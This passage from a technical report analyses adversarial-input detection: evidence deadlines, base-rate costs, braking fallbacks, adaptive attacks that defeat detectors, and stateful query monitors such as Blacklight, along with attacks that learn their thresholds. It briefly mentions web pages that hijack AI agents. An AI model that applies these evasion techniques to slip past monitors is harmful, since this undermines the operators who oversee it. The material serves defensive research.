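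The same rule would cause a false alarm about every four minutes on a camera, even if the flags were independent. Requiring four flags among the last six inputs would reduce this to one every five days and still catch the least obvious case within twelve inputs 93.6 percent of the time. Successive camera frames are correlated, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice. Sateesan and Dushku accept that the rule needs testing on normal inputs in their original order.

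### Inputs that slow the system down

An attacker can also target the time budget directly, because some inputs take more work to process than others. A program that tracks objects, for example, has more to do when it receives more of them. An input that causes unusually heavy work can delay the model, the detector or any other software that shares the processor. Gu and colleagues point out that the model's answer may stay the same, so a monitor that checks only the answer may miss the attack.

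Fixing one slow stage can move the delay to another. *TrackFlood* (2026) finds that when an object detector has no filtering step whose running time depends on the image, attacks can instead slow the tracking software that runs after the detector. It is less clear how practical such attacks are. Gu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation in which several published attacks failed to carry over to other models or data.

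The most direct protection is to limit how much work can enter each slow stage. Limiting a stage's output doesn't help that stage, because it has already done the work. But a limit can discard real objects in a crowded scene. The system could instead raise an alarm whenever the detector finishes late, although an attacker could then trigger the fallback just by slowing the detector.

### How much evidence each deadline allows

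Weaker attacks take longer to detect by accumulating scores, so the deadline limits how weak an attack the detector can stop. The table shows the smallest shift in the scores that a detector can catch before the deadline in 96 percent of attacks, with one false alarm an hour. It assumes independent scores, an attack that alters every frame, and a CUSUM designed for exactly that shift. The last row uses a single-frame threshold.

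| Time for gathering evidence | Frames | Smallest shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1,200 | 0.15 |
| Braking from 100 m, dry road | 35 | 1.0 |
| Braking from 100 m, wet road | 15 | 1.6 |
| Braking from 60 m, dry road | 5 | 2.9 |
| One input | 1 | 5.9 |

If a detector has a minute or more to raise the alarm, as with a water tank that fills slowly, it can accumulate scores that are almost uninformative individually. With one or two seconds, accumulating scores still helps a lot, but each frame must provide a fair amount of evidence. With a quarter of a second, the attack must already be fairly obvious in each frame. If a single input can cause the harm, the detector must decide from that input alone, and it is useful only if it separates attacked and normal inputs almost completely.

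A cautious early response can sometimes extend the deadline. If the car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², after a few suspicious frames while the detector collects more evidence, the deadline at 100 m moves from 2.0 to as much as 4.3 seconds. The threshold for gentle braking can be lower than the one for an emergency stop because a false alarm only slows the car briefly. The lock has no comparable option because it can't partly open while it waits for another image.

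## What false alarms and missed attacks cost

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per input produces 72 false alarms an hour on a car camera that takes 20 frames a second. If the car braked hard at each one, it would be unusable. At the same rate, a language-model service that handles a million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 1,000 of them. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how often attacks happen, how much harm a missed attack does, and what the system does after an alarm.

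### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one input in a million is an attack, and that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of normal inputs. In a million inputs it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct one. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

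Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Overlooking this because the detector catches 99 percent of attacks is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. The table shows how many alarms would be real.

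| False-alarm rate per record | Intrusion records detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

Missing 30 percent of the intrusion records hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate makes nearly every alarm false. The intrusion figures are assumptions, and Axelsson admits that real figures are hard to find. The conclusion would still hold unless attacks were very common.

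These percentages matter most when a person has to respond to the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting a system by the time half of its alarms were false.

For a detector that accumulates evidence, it is useful to compare false alarms per hour with attacks per hour. Suppose one attack begins in every million hours of driving. A detector with a mean time between false alarms of one hour, the setting used in most of the earlier delay calculations, would raise about a million false alarms for every correct alarm.

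### When an alarm is worth raising

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if a missed attack would be bad enough. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two extremes: acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The usual way to choose between them is to compare expected costs. The system should raise an alarm on input x when:

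P(attack | x) · C_miss > P(no attack | x) · C_false

C_miss is the cost of a missed attack and C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem turns this into a threshold for the likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence that CUSUM also uses:

p₁(x) / p₀(x) > (C_false / C_miss) · (1 − π) / π

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one input in a million is an attack, the evidence must favour an attack by 1,000,000 / 10,000, or 100 to 1, to justify flagging an input. An input that just meets this threshold has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack, but it is worth flagging because preventing one miss outweighs up to 10,000 false alarms.

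The same reasoning shows whether a detector is worth having. The table uses the detector from the first example, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit. It assumes that a correct alarm prevents all the harm.

| Cost of one missed attack | Cost per million inputs, no detector | Cost per million inputs, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
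| 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

If a missed attack does only 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector makes the total harm ten times as large. If a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm, the detector reduces the total by 89 percent, even though 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false.

An automatic response can follow this rule, but a person probably won't. Keeping half of all alarms real might require an alarm threshold of about a million to 1, instead of 100 to 1. The difference is 9.2 units of log-likelihood. In the running example, where an attack shifts the scores by 1, collecting that much evidence takes about 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds.

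One attack per million inputs is also a very high base rate for a car, because at 20 frames a second it would mean an attack every 14 hours. With one attack per million hours of driving and the same costs, the evidence must favour an attack by 7.2 million to 1. In the running example, collecting that much evidence takes about 32 frames on average, nearly all of the 35 available at 100 m on a dry road.

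### An attacker who chooses the moment

The cost rule treats the base rate as fixed, like the failure rate of a pump, but an attacker can change it. If a water company hasn't seen an attack in ten years, the rule sets a high threshold, which makes an attack more likely to succeed. A yearly average also can't show how likely an attack is at the hour when it would do the most damage.

Ghafouri and colleagues replace the base rate with a game against an attacker who knows the threshold and picks the most damaging time to start. Over a period of T hours, the defender's loss is:

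loss = C · FP · T + Σ D(k)

Here C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, FP is the probability of a false alarm in any given hour, and D(k) is the damage an undetected attack does in hour k. The sum runs from the start of the attack to the alarm. Lowering the threshold increases the first term but shortens the sum. The best threshold minimizes the loss when the attacker picks the starting time that is worst for the defender.

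They tested this on one day of demand in a water network, with damage proportional to demand. When each false alarm counted as 8 units of loss, the best fixed threshold had a detection delay of 6 hours. The worst attack began in hour 9 and did 99 units of damage, and the total loss was about 182 units.

They then let the threshold vary during the day, with each change adding 10 units to the loss. The best schedule allowed a delay of 23 hours until hour 11, cut it to 1 hour between hours 12 and 15, when demand was high, and then raised it to 3 hours. The worst attack did 39 units of damage under this schedule, and the total loss fell by 24 percent to about 139. The entire reduction came from less damage, because false alarms and threshold changes together added about 100 units to the loss, compared with 83 from false alarms under the fixed threshold.

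This approach is weak because it assumes an attack will happen each day. The fixed threshold causes about ten false alarms a day, which is reasonable only if attacks are very frequent. If there were one attack a year, false alarms would cost the company about 30,000 units a year, but an attack that went unnoticed for a whole day could do at most 364 units of damage, by the study's figures.

The defender can therefore use the game to work out when an attack would come, but still has to estimate whether one will come at all. Choosing thresholds at random, as Umsonst and colleagues suggest, makes an attack harder to plan, but the defender still needs that estimate.

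### How the fallback sets both costs

C_miss and C_false depend on the fallback, not on the detector. A false alarm causes whatever loss comes from using the fallback unnecessarily, and a correct alarm is worth only the harm that the fallback prevents. The table compares the main fallbacks.

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | Limits after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A car behind may collide | Must start before the deadline |
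| Gentle braking | A short delay | May not prevent the crash |
| Simpler controller | Worse driving for a time | Must not depend on the attacked input |
| Handover to a person | An interruption, and less trust in later alarms | The person needs time to react |
| Refusing a request | An honest user gets no answer | The attacker can try again |

In the cost rule, C_miss should be the harm that the fallback would prevent, which may be less than the whole harm of the attack. If an alarm comes after the deadline, the fallback prevents nothing, so even strong evidence of an attack doesn't justify using it.

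Under the cost rule, gentle braking could begin sooner than an emergency stop because it requires less evidence. Suppose gentle braking does a hundredth as much harm as an unnecessary emergency stop but prevents only half of the harm from a crash. If one input per million is an attack and a crash is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary emergency stop, gentle braking needs evidence of only 2 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for the emergency stop. In the running example, gentle braking could therefore begin about 8 frames, or 0.4 seconds, sooner.

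Handover has the opposite problem, because a person needs time as well as good evidence. In one set of US regulators' test procedures for emergency braking, a tester presses the brake about 1 second after the car's collision warning. That delay would use 20 of the braking car's 35 frames at 100 m on a dry road. On a wet road, where the deadline is 1 second away, it would leave no time to collect evidence. A driver who isn't expecting the warning may take longer.

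Refusing an honest user's request does comparatively little harm, since the user can often rephrase it. This is one reason a language-model service can tolerate a false-alarm rate that would make a car unusable. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse 0.05 percent of queries, a rate that would produce 36 alarms an hour on a camera recording 20 frames per second. Wrongly suspending a user's account does more harm, so suspension requires stronger evidence than a single refusal.

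### Unwarranted braking on real roads

Many vehicles already have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Official records of unwarranted braking are the best available evidence of the harm a false alarm can cause on the road. None of these records describes an attack, so they are evidence about braking as a fallback, not about detectors of adversarial inputs.

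*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports that may relate to trucks braking with no apparent obstacle ahead. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, although the document's table lists a fatal incident but no deaths. Daimler told NHTSA that in the vast majority of cases the braking was very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. Some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane, according to the trade magazine Land Line in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026).

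A similar investigation covers around 3 million Hondas. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints, along with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Honda said some customers may not have understood the system's limitations. But according to NHTSA, many drivers complained that dealers either could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. A detector that responds to a brief coincidence of light and shadow could easily cause problems that nobody can reproduce, which makes them hard to correct.

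By contrast, NHTSA identified no collisions when it investigated sudden slowing in Teslas using cruise control or Autopilot, which are separate from emergency braking. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA counted reports on 25,900 of them before closing it with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds, and they usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A loss of 15 mph in 2 seconds is about 3.4 m/s², close to the gentle braking in the earlier example. NHTSA found a "low demonstrated hazard" but did not rule out a defect.

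About 7 percent of the truck reports involved a crash, compared with none of the Tesla reports. Drivers are much more likely to report braking that ends in a crash, so the 7 percent figure probably overstates the chance that a false alarm in a truck causes one. The typical speed reduction was smaller in the trucks, so it doesn't explain the difference. The ability to override the braking, the vehicle's weight and the distance to the traffic behind may matter more. This suggests that if a fallback brakes the vehicle, a driver who can see that the road is clear should be able to cancel the braking quickly.

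Judging by the truck figures, false alarms also have to be very rare. If each of the 250,000 trucks drove for only 1,000 hours a year, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 hours would cause 250,000 unwarranted stops a year. The regulator is investigating after 347 reports in total. The true number of incidents is certainly higher, because many go unreported, but a false alarm rate that looks low in a research paper could still be far too high for a fleet.

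Unwarranted braking often has ordinary causes. Truck drivers have blamed guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* (2026), also from Land Line, describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose software failed to save the radar's settings. The software then used a radar position too far to the left, so it could register vehicles in the next lane as obstacles ahead. Paccar estimates that the fault affects only 0.1 percent of the recalled trucks, and it had received no reports of injuries. A detector of adversarial inputs could have the same kind of fault if someone replaced the camera without repeating the calibration.

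The US rules for new cars limit both missed detections and false alarms. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires cars to stop before hitting a test vehicle or dummy pedestrian. In another test, with a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks, the system may not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking, so even gentle braking at 3 m/s² would fail.

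This test is a poor measure of how often false alarms occur in ordinary driving. The standard requires a dry road, no rain or fog, and no overhead structures, so the tests leave out the overpass shadows that drivers complain about. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the standard from 2029 to 2031 for major carmakers. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says current systems have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and its risks.

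### Restoring control after an alarm

Stopping is not always the safest response, so a system may need to keep operating without the suspect input. The right substitute depends on what went wrong. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a backup sensor for a broken camera and filtering for images with moderate noise. When the camera shows a kind of object the model has never learned, they advise against relying on a better estimate, because no answer the model can give would be correct. A backup sensor doesn't help when an attack affects both sensors.

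In the braking car, the system could take its last trustworthy distance estimate and subtract the distance the car has travelled since. Suppose the estimate was 60 m when the car was moving at 20 m/s, and the alarm comes 1 second later, when the car has slowed steadily to 18 m/s. The car has travelled 19 m, so the stopped car is 41 m ahead. To stop 2 m short of it, the controller must brake at 18² / (2 × 39), or about 4.2 m/s², which the brakes can easily do. A 2 percent error in the speed reading would change the distance by about 0.4 m, compared with an error of almost 20 m in the attack.

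The system has to go back to a distance estimate from before the attack, not just before the alarm, because an attack that takes 19 frames to detect has already corrupted the 19 most recent estimates. CUSUM's best estimate of when the attack began is the last time its running total was zero, so the system can discard every distance estimate since then. During a weak attack, the total may return to zero several times, so it is safer to go back somewhat further.

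This method makes false alarms much less harmful. If there was no attack, the calculated distance will be close to the camera's estimate, and the car will brake almost as it would have anyway. The cost rule then allows a lower threshold, which raises the alarm earlier. But the method assumes that the vehicle ahead stays still and that nobody has tampered with the speed reading. If the obstacle came into view after the attack began, the car has no trustworthy estimate to use and must slow down or stop.

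Errors in the calculated distance also grow with time, so this can be used to finish one manoeuvre safely but not to drive home. The system must eventually decide whether to use the camera again. If it switches back as soon as the scores look normal, an attacker can pause until it does and then start again. If it waits for a mechanic to inspect the car, every false alarm takes the car off the road.

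### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

A detector gives attackers another way to make a car brake suddenly. An image that looks strange may be enough, even if it doesn't fool the network that estimates distance. The 36 alarms in runs where painted lines did not make the car crash would all count as successes for an attacker who wanted it to stop.

The measured false-alarm rate doesn't limit this, because it was measured on normal inputs. A detector might raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving and still raise one every time a car passes a particular poster. If 1,000 cars with this detector passed the poster each hour, they could make 1,000 unnecessary stops an hour.

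The defender has to consider both the worst an attacker can do without setting off an alarm and the worst an attacker can do by setting one off. Lowering the threshold reduces the harm from undetected attacks but makes it easier for an attacker to trigger an alarm deliberately. If the fallback is an emergency stop on a motorway, the detector could make the car less safe overall, particularly if the distance network would have been difficult to fool.

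A permanent shutdown is especially easy to exploit. In the earlier example of Singh's betting monitor, four violations in a row would stop an AI agent if the monitor bet on a single rate. An attacker who can cause them but can't steal anything valuable can still put the agent out of service until someone restarts it.

An attacker can also set off false alarms to prepare for a real attack. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will respond less carefully. An attacker could produce the same effect by setting off alarms for days until the operator raised the threshold or switched the detector off. Standard No. 127 partly prevents this for emergency braking by barring carmakers from providing a control that turns the system off, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles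 and towing. Drivers therefore keep the protection but must also put up with the false alarms.

Requiring a second source of evidence before the most disruptive response makes it harder for an attacker to trigger that response deliberately. The car could brake gently when only the camera detector raises an alarm, and brake hard only when radar also shows an obstacle. But an attacker who can also hide an obstacle from the radar would prevent the emergency stop. An attacker can also defeat a limit on responses per hour by using it up with harmless alarms before beginning the real attack.

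If attackers may trigger alarms on purpose, the safest fallback is to remove only what the attacker supplied. For example, if a web page contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, the agent can discard the page and continue with the user's task. An attacker who puts alarming text on their own page then only causes the agent to ignore that page. A car has no equivalent fallback because it can't discard the road ahead.

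## Whether detection survives an attacker who adapts

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can search for an input that fools the model and still scores as normal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used this approach to defeat all ten detectors it tested, which other researchers had proposed within about a year. Newer detectors that judge each input on its own have mostly fared no better. But these attackers usually worked on a private copy of the system, with as much time as they liked. A running system can be harder to attack, particularly if the attacker has to test inputs on it and the operator records them.

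### The record of single-input detectors

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first did not know a detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew what kind of detector it was and how its designers had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Against the second, five detectors did not force the attacker to alter the image any more, three forced slightly larger changes, and two forced larger changes only on simple data sets.

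One of the ten detectors was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the first attacker's images. The second attacker succeeded every time, and the average size of the alteration rose by only about 10 percent (from 2.05 to 2.26). On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which its designers had not claimed to cover, it caught 70 percent of the first attacker's images but also wrongly flagged 40 percent of normal ones.

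Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. The third attacker could train a similar detector and design alterations to fool that one, because an alteration that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against informed attackers. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose thirteen recent defences, some of them detectors, and got past all thirteen. The designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original tests, but each had to be adjusted to its target. A designer's failure to break their own detector is therefore weak evidence that nobody else can.

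More recent papers report this weakness more openly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector and tests it on CIFAR-10 against a fully informed attacker. Used on its own, with false alarms on 5 percent of normal images, the detector had a robust accuracy of only 21 to 23 percent. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly or the detector flags.

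*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden, compares four detectors, one of them new, on four sets of images. The new detector trains several networks to imitate another network on clean images, then scores each input by how badly they imitate it there. Against a fully informed attacker, all four detectors failed on two of the sets, and only the new one still worked on the other two. The Mahalanobis distance failed on all four sets, though it did well in Gasimov's tests, where the attacker didn't know about the detector. Rojas used one general type of informed attack, so an attack tailored to the new detector might still defeat it.

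*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a weak attack doesn't make a detector look strong. *GraphRectify* (2026) similarly uses attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that these defeats happened only because nobody has found the right detector yet. It links detectors to robust classifiers, which label altered images correctly and which researchers have struggled for years to build.

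A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it accepts the clean image with the right label and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Distance could be measured as the largest change to any colour value, for example. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose that ε is 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, and an attacker changes each value in a picture of a stop sign by at most 4. The classifier works in two steps:

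1. It runs the detector on the altered picture. If there is no alarm, it uses the detector's label, which must be right because the picture is within 8 of the clean one.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all the pictures within 4 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the clean picture, which is within 4 of the altered one. If the search finds a different picture first, that picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the clean one, so the detector must label it "stop sign" too. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

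This classifier would be far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each could move by up to 4 in either direction, so the classifier might have to search about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. The theorem is more useful for checking published claims. If a detector really has 90 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 8, then a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 4 must exist, however slow. The best classifiers in 2021 reached about 79 percent at that distance. Tramèr checked the claims for 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

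Tramèr argues that such a good classifier would be surprising even though it is impossibly slow, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and the main limit seems to be the amount of training data, which the construction doesn't increase. This is a judgement about the state of research, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

Tramèr's theorem does not show that detection is impossible. A detector with 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 8 would be consistent with what classifiers could do in 2021. A fast detector could also exist where no fast classifier does. The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, or to inputs that weren't produced by a small alteration, such as the genuine stop sign beside a motorway.

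Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. This detector raises an alarm if any image within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. But it also rejects or mislabels every normal image on which the classifier isn't robust. If the classifier is robust on 79 percent of normal images, that would be the other 21 percent, or about four images a second on a camera that takes 20 frames a second.

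### What changes when the target is running

Both theorems concern a detector that examines one input at a time. But a running system can store earlier inputs, and an attack on it may have to keep working over time.

An attack on the braking car has to get past the detector in frame after frame. Suppose a detector like the one in *A Few Large Shifts* raised an alarm on 23 percent of an informed attacker's frames and 5 percent of normal ones. If successive frames were independent, a CUSUM test on these alarms, limited to one false alarm an hour, would take about 59 frames on average to detect the attack. Even this weak detector would therefore provide usable evidence within 3 seconds, but that is too slow for the car, which has 35 frames at 100 m on a dry road.

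Assuming independence between frames also favors the detector. A painted pattern that gets past it in one frame will probably get past it in the next, because the two frames are nearly identical. A detector that uses earlier frames can also be evaded, as PercepGuard was. But attackers face practical limits. Someone who alters the camera's images directly has only 50 milliseconds to compute each alteration, and someone who paints the road needs one pattern that works from every distance.

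The attacker may also be unable to see whether an input raised an alarm. An attacker learns less from a service that silently records alarms than from one that refuses a request at once. Some responses can't be hidden, such as a car braking. Secrecy also doesn't help against an attacker who can train a substitute model or buy the same car and test it.

An attacker who has no copy of the model and no good substitute must probe the live system. Usually the attacker starts with one image, sends the service many slightly different versions, and uses its answers to decide what to try next. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of queries at between a thousand and a million. The operator receives every query, and most look almost the same.

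### Storing queries to detect probing

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of the finished adversarial image. Their service keeps a history of the images each account has sent. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and is trained so that an image and a slightly shifted or rotated copy get similar lists. For each new query, the detector averages its distance to the k most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the service cancels the account.

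They set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of normal training images would cause an alarm if the images arrived in random order. This is well below the 5 percent common in earlier research, but they accept that a real service may need an even lower rate, because each false alarm might make an honest user lose their account.

Chen and colleagues measure success by the number of accounts an attacker has to open. In the version that later researchers tested, k was 50, so the detector needed 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attack of 10,000 queries would therefore use up at most about 200 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if every account needs a new credit card or phone number, but hardly one if accounts are free.

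Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing each query with those from all accounts. It rounds the colour values coarsely, cuts the image into short stretches and turns each stretch into a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the original. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share many codes, so Blacklight can find a match by looking up the codes in a table instead of comparing the new image with every stored one. It rejects a query that matches an earlier one too closely, but doesn't ban the account.

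In tests on five attacks, Blacklight usually raised its first alarm after 2 to 6 queries. It needed just under 40 for the one attack that begins with a very different image. When attackers continued from new accounts after each alarm, none succeeded against Blacklight, while 78 to 100 percent succeeded against the method of Chen and colleagues.

### How rejections help the attacker

The attacker also learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used these responses to estimate how different successive queries had to be to avoid rejection, and then kept their queries just beyond that limit. This resembles a stealthy attack on a control system, except that the attacker learns the threshold by testing it.

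They tried this on the two defences already described, as well as on PIHA, which uses another kind of image fingerprint, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier.

| Defence | Compares with queries from | Earlier queries it compares with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same account | 50 most similar | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | All accounts | Most similar one | Rejects the query |
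| PIHA | All accounts | Most similar one | Rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | The same account | 11 most similar | Rejects the query |

The best versions of the attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against all four defences, while ordinary attacks almost never succeeded against the best defence. The defences were active throughout, including while the attacker was learning the limit. Feng and colleagues also changed the defences in several ways, but the attack's success rate remained high.

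*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* presented another attack in January 2026. In its tests, Blacklight detected 95 to 100 percent of the runs by rival attacks but none of the runs by the new attack.

The obvious remedy is to flag queries that are less similar to one another, but this also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse this trade-off. Their simplest detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number, and flags a query if every rounded value matches those of an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each value. If f is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate is at most:

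1 − (1 − q)(1 − f), where q = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and q is the probability that the noise leaves all the rounded values unchanged when the image's values start as whole numbers. The published formula differs because it uses the probability that the noise changes every value, while the proof needs the probability that it changes at least one. The published limit is still valid, but for an ordinary image it is so close to 100 percent that it rules out nothing.

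For an image of 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the corrected formula gives a limit of 99.8 percent when β is 0.1, 82 percent when β is 0.125 and 7 percent when β is 0.15. A slightly noisier search can therefore evade this detector almost completely. Blacklight is less fragile because it needs only some of an image's codes to match.

Hooda and colleagues also prove a limit for a broad class of detectors, but it restricts them only when the attacker's noise is larger than the typical distance between two unrelated images. An attacker would learn little from queries that noisy. The paper's experiments on up to a million images are better evidence. For both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and noisier queries made the trade-off worse.

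### Looking at the whole sequence

Blacklight and PIHA compare each new query with its closest match among earlier queries, so an attacker can evade them by keeping every pair of queries just different enough. A detector can counter this by accumulating evidence over many queries, as CUSUM does over frames.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that represents each query as a point in a graph and links it to the most similar earlier queries. When an attacker tries variations of one image, the queries form a cluster, which then links to a slightly better image with its own cluster of variations. Honest users' images mostly form scattered points. A quick statistical check clears most queries, and a neural network examines the shape of the graph for the rest.

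Against the attack from Feng and colleagues, the graph method reduced the success rate to 4.08 percent, compared with 77.63 percent for Blacklight and 87.72 percent for PIHA. It raised false alarms on 0.04 percent of normal queries and was faster than the other two. But the attack predates the graph method and is designed to keep individual pairs of queries apart. An attacker who knew about the graph could try to imitate the scattered pattern of honest use, perhaps by mixing several searches together. This would probably lengthen the search, but the published success rate doesn't show by how much.

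### Fixed cameras and other harmless repetition

Some honest users also send long series of almost identical images. A security camera in a car park may produce thousands a day, and a detector that checks only for similarity will flag them as probing.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. When a series of similar queries arrives, the detector tracks the model's confidence in its first answer across the series. An attacker uses each result to choose the next query, so this confidence tends to drift in one direction. The detector applies a standard test for correlation over time and raises an alarm only if it finds one. The first check also makes secret random choices, so its limit is harder to learn.

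They tested five attacks hidden among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of which were camera stills. The table shows the average results on ImageNet.

| Detector | Attack queries caught | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted for this test | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity check and confidence check | 100% | 6% |

The new detector took an average of about 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. It was slower than Blacklight to raise a first alarm, but still caught attacks early in a search that needs thousands of queries. The attack from Feng and colleagues also failed against it, because avoiding detection required changing the images too much. A 6 percent false-alarm rate would still be too high for most services, although few receive so many camera stills.

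It is also unclear how well the confidence check would work on real video. Lee and colleagues expect a model's confidence in one harmless frame to be independent of its confidence in the next, but a car that stays in view for ten seconds will probably affect all the frames in a similar way. In the main test, the researchers shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any correlation between successive frames. In a separate test with successive stills, the detector raised no false alarms in 100 series of 50 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent of series.

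A different way to handle repetition is to ignore similar inputs unless the model gives them different answers. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor called Clemont on this principle. It compares each new input x and output z with every earlier pair (x′, z′), and raises an alarm if:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and d(z, z′) > δ

The first distance measures how different the inputs are, and the second measures how different the outputs are. A thousand almost identical pictures of an empty car park cause no alarm if the model labels them all the same way. If an attacker sends a picture of a stop sign and later an altered copy that the model labels as a speed limit sign, the monitor raises an alarm and shows the operator both pictures.

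The monitor can make this comparison only if the original, or something close to it, is in the history. If the attacker prepares the altered picture elsewhere and sends only that, the monitor may have nothing to compare it with. Harmless changes can also cause alarms, as when a small object enters the picture and correctly changes the label. In the researchers' tests, robustly trained models caused fewer alarms, but most still caused some.

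### How much history to keep

Any detector that stores queries has to decide when to delete them. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values of one byte each, so a million pictures a day take up about 150 GB. A fingerprint of 50 32-byte codes takes 1,600 bytes, so fingerprints of the same million pictures take up 1.6 GB. Fingerprints also reduce the privacy risk, because the service doesn't have to store its users' pictures.

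Searching the history also takes time. Gupta and colleagues' simplest monitor compares each new input with every stored one, so the time per input grows steadily as the system runs. To speed this up, they put older inputs in an index that they rebuild at intervals, and search only the newest inputs one by one. A decision still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds with the largest models and inputs they tested. That delay might be acceptable for a service that holds back its answers, but not for the braking car.

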